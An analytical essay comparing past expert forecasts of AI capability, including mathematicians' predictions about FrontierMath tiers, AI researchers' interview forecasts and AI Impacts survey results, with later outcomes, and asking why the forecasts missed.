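Two of Owen's interviewees differed by far more than 20 points about a single task. One gave 60%, which means a speed-up of 2.2 with *s* = 10. The other expected to save only hours or days in a project of several months. If the task takes three days in sixty, the speed-up is 1.05. Both could be right about their own jobs, so a forecast for "AI research" depends heavily on whom the forecaster asked.

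The law assumes a fixed set of tasks done one after another. If researchers respond to faster coding by running more experiments, or if they plan the next project while a model trains, the formula no longer describes what they gain.

### What mathematicians expected of FrontierMath

Enough time has passed to check only a few forecasts of this kind, including some about FrontierMath. More than 60 mathematicians helped write this set of problems, which Epoch AI released in November 2024. Its three tiers ranged from hard undergraduate work to exploratory questions that a new doctoral student might meet. The best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reports that Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, thought the third tier would "resist AIs for several years". Igor Pak of UCLA thought AI would solve some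 of the problems in 5 or 10 years and might not solve others for 50.

In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4 to FrontierMath. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, each condensing perhaps a few weeks of research into one question. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) recounts what followed in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). At launch, all the models together had solved three of the problems, relying on correct but poorly justified assumptions. Epoch AI wrote on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months after launch, AI had solved every problem at least once, and Epoch AI called the tier saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to show much further improvement.

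| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

Tao's "several years" turned out to be less than two, assuming that models good enough to saturate Tier 4 can also solve most of Tier 3. His prediction was vague, so the miss looks moderate. Epoch AI's prediction of "decades" was much further off, though it applied only to some problems.

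The jump from 38% to 83% is partly due to corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, correcting 12 of the 50 in Tier 4 and removing 7. If each of these 19 flaws had caused a right answer to be marked wrong, no model could have scored above 62% on the original set, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would have been about 60% of the possible maximum. This is an extreme case, because some flaws may have been harmless. The errors also surprised Epoch AI, which in October 2025 knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% to be safe.

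OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of it, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives some evidence that OpenAI's models hadn't simply seen the answers. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems used for testing. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the ones that Epoch AI had kept back. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but seeing the answers would be expected to produce the opposite pattern. The comparison doesn't cover Astra, which came later.

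### The skills they thought AI lacked

Around the time of the launch, Epoch AI interviewed Tao, Timothy Gowers, Richard Borcherds and Evan Chen, an expert on mathematical olympiads. They said AI would mainly need specialist knowledge and the ability to learn from failure. Tao said that in many areas of research only about a dozen papers contain the relevant ideas, which gives a model very little to learn from. He also said that models could suggest plausible strategies but were bad at working out what a failed attempt had taught them. Mathematicians publish their best proofs and leave out the bad ideas, so a model that learns from published work has few examples of anyone recovering from a mistake.

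Models seem to have overcome the first obstacle quickly, since the mathematicians who studied o3-mini's reasoning in 2025 were already impressed by its knowledge. It is less clear whether they have overcome the second. FrontierMath lets a model run code and work at great length before it answers, so the model can make many failed attempts. But the score doesn't show whether a model that got the right answer learned from its failures or just kept trying.

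The interviewees also suggested ways to help AI acquire these skills: recording mathematicians as they corrected their own mistakes, and using proof-checking programs to generate artificial examples. They didn't mention reinforcement learning on a model's own chains of reasoning, which Epoch AI added, noting that OpenAI's o1 model already used it. The mathematicians may have been right about which skills AI lacked and still have had little idea how soon it would acquire them, which would be unsurprising given that their expertise is in mathematics.

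Their forecasts about research, as opposed to FrontierMath, are still open. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at research in "about ten years or so". Tao didn't expect AI to do research unassisted within three or four years. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that by July 2026 AI had already made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics, such as its result on the unit distance problem. Tao was wrong within two years if one such result counts as doing research unassisted, but he may still be right if he meant doing ordinary research without help.

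Borcherds distrusted mathematicians on this subject because of what strong chess players had told him two or three decades earlier. They said that computers would never understand some things about chess and that the programs would soon stop improving, but the programs kept improving. The chess players may have described their own understanding accurately and been wrong only in assuming that a computer needed it to win.

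### Solved problems and open ones

Mathematicians usually have to prove things, while FrontierMath problems require an answer. The essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that contests with numerical answers require quite different skills from a working mathematician's. In the American contest AIME, for instance, the main idea is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems, and the hard part is doing the calculation correctly in about 12 minutes.

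A Tier 4 problem is much harder than that, but it still has a known answer, and its author found that answer in weeks. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI models on problems that nobody had solved. Bloom chose 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős from a list of 652 open ones. A model had to prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check, for no more than $300 per problem. Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none.

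The 97.6% and 3% scores don't measure how much of a mathematician's job AI can do. Every problem in the second set was included because mathematicians had failed to solve it. A good number theorist given $300 worth of time on each would probably solve none. The low score therefore doesn't show that AI lacks a skill mathematicians have.

Announcements of individual successes have the opposite fault. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a lecture in which Tao complained that companies announce the problems AI solves but not the ones it doesn't, so nobody can work out a success rate. Outsiders also often don't know what the attempts cost, how much mathematicians helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. In August 2026 a reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. A fair number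 had found AI helpful in their research, but in limited ways.

### How Owen's interviewees have done so far

Owen's interviewees made five-year predictions in 2024, so the outcomes won't be known until 2029. Two expected AI agents to do half or more of their current work by writing code and running experiments from descriptions in ordinary language. Two expected only modest help, and one of these called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four expected AI assistants to keep improving without fully automating many tasks. Most of the eight said they had little confidence in their predictions.

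After a little over two years, the leading companies look most like the world the two optimists described. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for the share of its approved code that AI wrote, which rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By November the share was above 90%, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concludes from public evidence that these companies are close to handing the execution of research work over to AI entirely. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. A day of agent effort may not produce as much as a day of human labour, but the optimists were close in their prediction of who would do the work.

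The pessimists' upper bound of 50% is harder to judge. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic is well above that, but it is uncertain and is about the company's progress rather than one researcher's productivity. Owen's interviewees also included people from universities and non-profits, whose work may have changed less than Anthropic's. For part of the period, the pessimists looked too hopeful, since METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced developers down.

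Automation has so far come first in engineering, as all eight researchers expected. But six of them doubted that AI would soon do the kinds of engineering task Owen showed them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says the best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. The six therefore seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

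The interviewees were more accurate in listing open-ended planning and novelty as obstacles, judging by the rejected papers in the test by Kirgis and colleagues. But one automated system has produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where the standard is usually lower than at the main conference.

### One machine, two dates

Interviews with eight people can't show what the whole field expects. AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers several times, and asks about the same future in two ways. It asks when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and when every *occupation* will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people.

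Machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task, because an occupation consists of tasks and the definitions concern what machines could do, not whether anyone chooses to use them. Researchers have consistently forecast that occupations would come later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, whose average forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task in 45 years and every occupation in 122. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the combined forecast of 2,778 participants in the 2023 survey put a 50% chance of the first at 2047 and of the second at 2116. They also expected the automation of their own occupation to come late.

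The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect to have AI that does everything better than people and then wait generations to put it to full use, while it does AI research better and more cheaply than they do. Probably few of them do. The order of the questions may explain some of the gap between their dates for all tasks and for all occupations. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents were asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. They therefore had a hard case in mind, and one hard case is enough to make the date for *all* occupations very late, since it is the date of the last one. The question about tasks gave them less reason to think of a particular example.

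They may also see more in a job than its tasks, such as noticing what needs doing or taking responsibility for it. If so, their later date for AI researchers could reflect knowledge of work that task lists leave out. Or they may just be reluctant to imagine their own replacement, and the survey can't show which explanation is right.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions. This is reasonable for someone who needs a single date and has no reason to prefer either wording. But the combined date would hide how much the answer depends on whether researchers are thinking of separate tasks or whole jobs. A forecaster who starts from a task list has already chosen the wording that gives the earlier date.

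### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast may have missed because the account of the work was wrong, because the forecaster misjudged how fast AI would improve, or, even if both were right, because the benchmark didn't capture the work.

The gap between researchers' forecasts for tasks and for occupations must come at least partly from how they get from tasks to jobs, or from how the questions were asked. A wrong view of AI can't explain it alone, because both questions concern the same machines and whatever researchers believe about progress should affect both answers.

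The optimists and pessimists among Owen's interviewees described research in much the same way, and Owen found that they disagreed mainly about when AI would be able to do the engineering. Their dates therefore differed because of their views of AI. Their shared description could still be wrong, but nothing that has happened so far suggests that they misjudged the role of coding in research.

AI Impacts' surveys also show how quickly views of AI can change. The date for all tasks was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the next one, a shift of thirteen years in fourteen months. The questions were mostly identical, and people's jobs had changed little in the meantime. AI Impacts had widened the survey from two publication venues to six, which could account for some of the shift, but ChatGPT had also come out between the two surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts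 and experienced forecasters, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This finding, too, concerns the pace of AI and not whether the experts could describe anyone's work.

FrontierMath is the hardest case to explain because Tao and Pak were making predictions about the benchmark's own problems. The difference between a benchmark and real research explains why mathematicians still have jobs after Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, but it doesn't excuse those predictions. At most, Tao and Pak may have underestimated how often a model could get the right number without the argument meant to lead to it.

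People who bet on AI progress also did badly, although they weren't relying on their own experience of mathematics. On the prediction market Manifold, traders in *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* did fairly well in July 2025, when they gave 2026 a 41% chance, the highest of any year. But they had seen eight more months of progress than Tao had when he spoke. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a score of 90% or more by the end of the year only about a 4% chance. Fable 5 and Astra both passed 90% by September. Some of those traders were probably forecasting the old, faulty set of problems. Even so, their error suggests that people could be surprised without having a mistaken picture of mathematicians' work.

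None of this shows whether AI acquired the skills the mathematicians had named or found a way around them. The best evidence comes from Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved. 量子位 quotes him as saying that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts and that Astra's solution was quite close to his own. His idea of what the problem required therefore seems to have been right, and only the expected date was wrong. But this is one problem out of 43, and Pantone was comparing the written solutions, which may not show how he or the model found them.

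Forecasters could explain wrong forecasts more easily if they asked experts separately when a model will gain a skill and when it will solve the problems thought to require it. If Epoch AI had asked Tao in 2024 when a model would be able to learn from a failed attempt, as well as when it would solve the third tier, someone could now test a model for that skill. If a model had solved the problems but failed the test, the problems didn't require the skill. If it passed, the mathematicians' list of required skills could still be right, and the mistake would be in the date.
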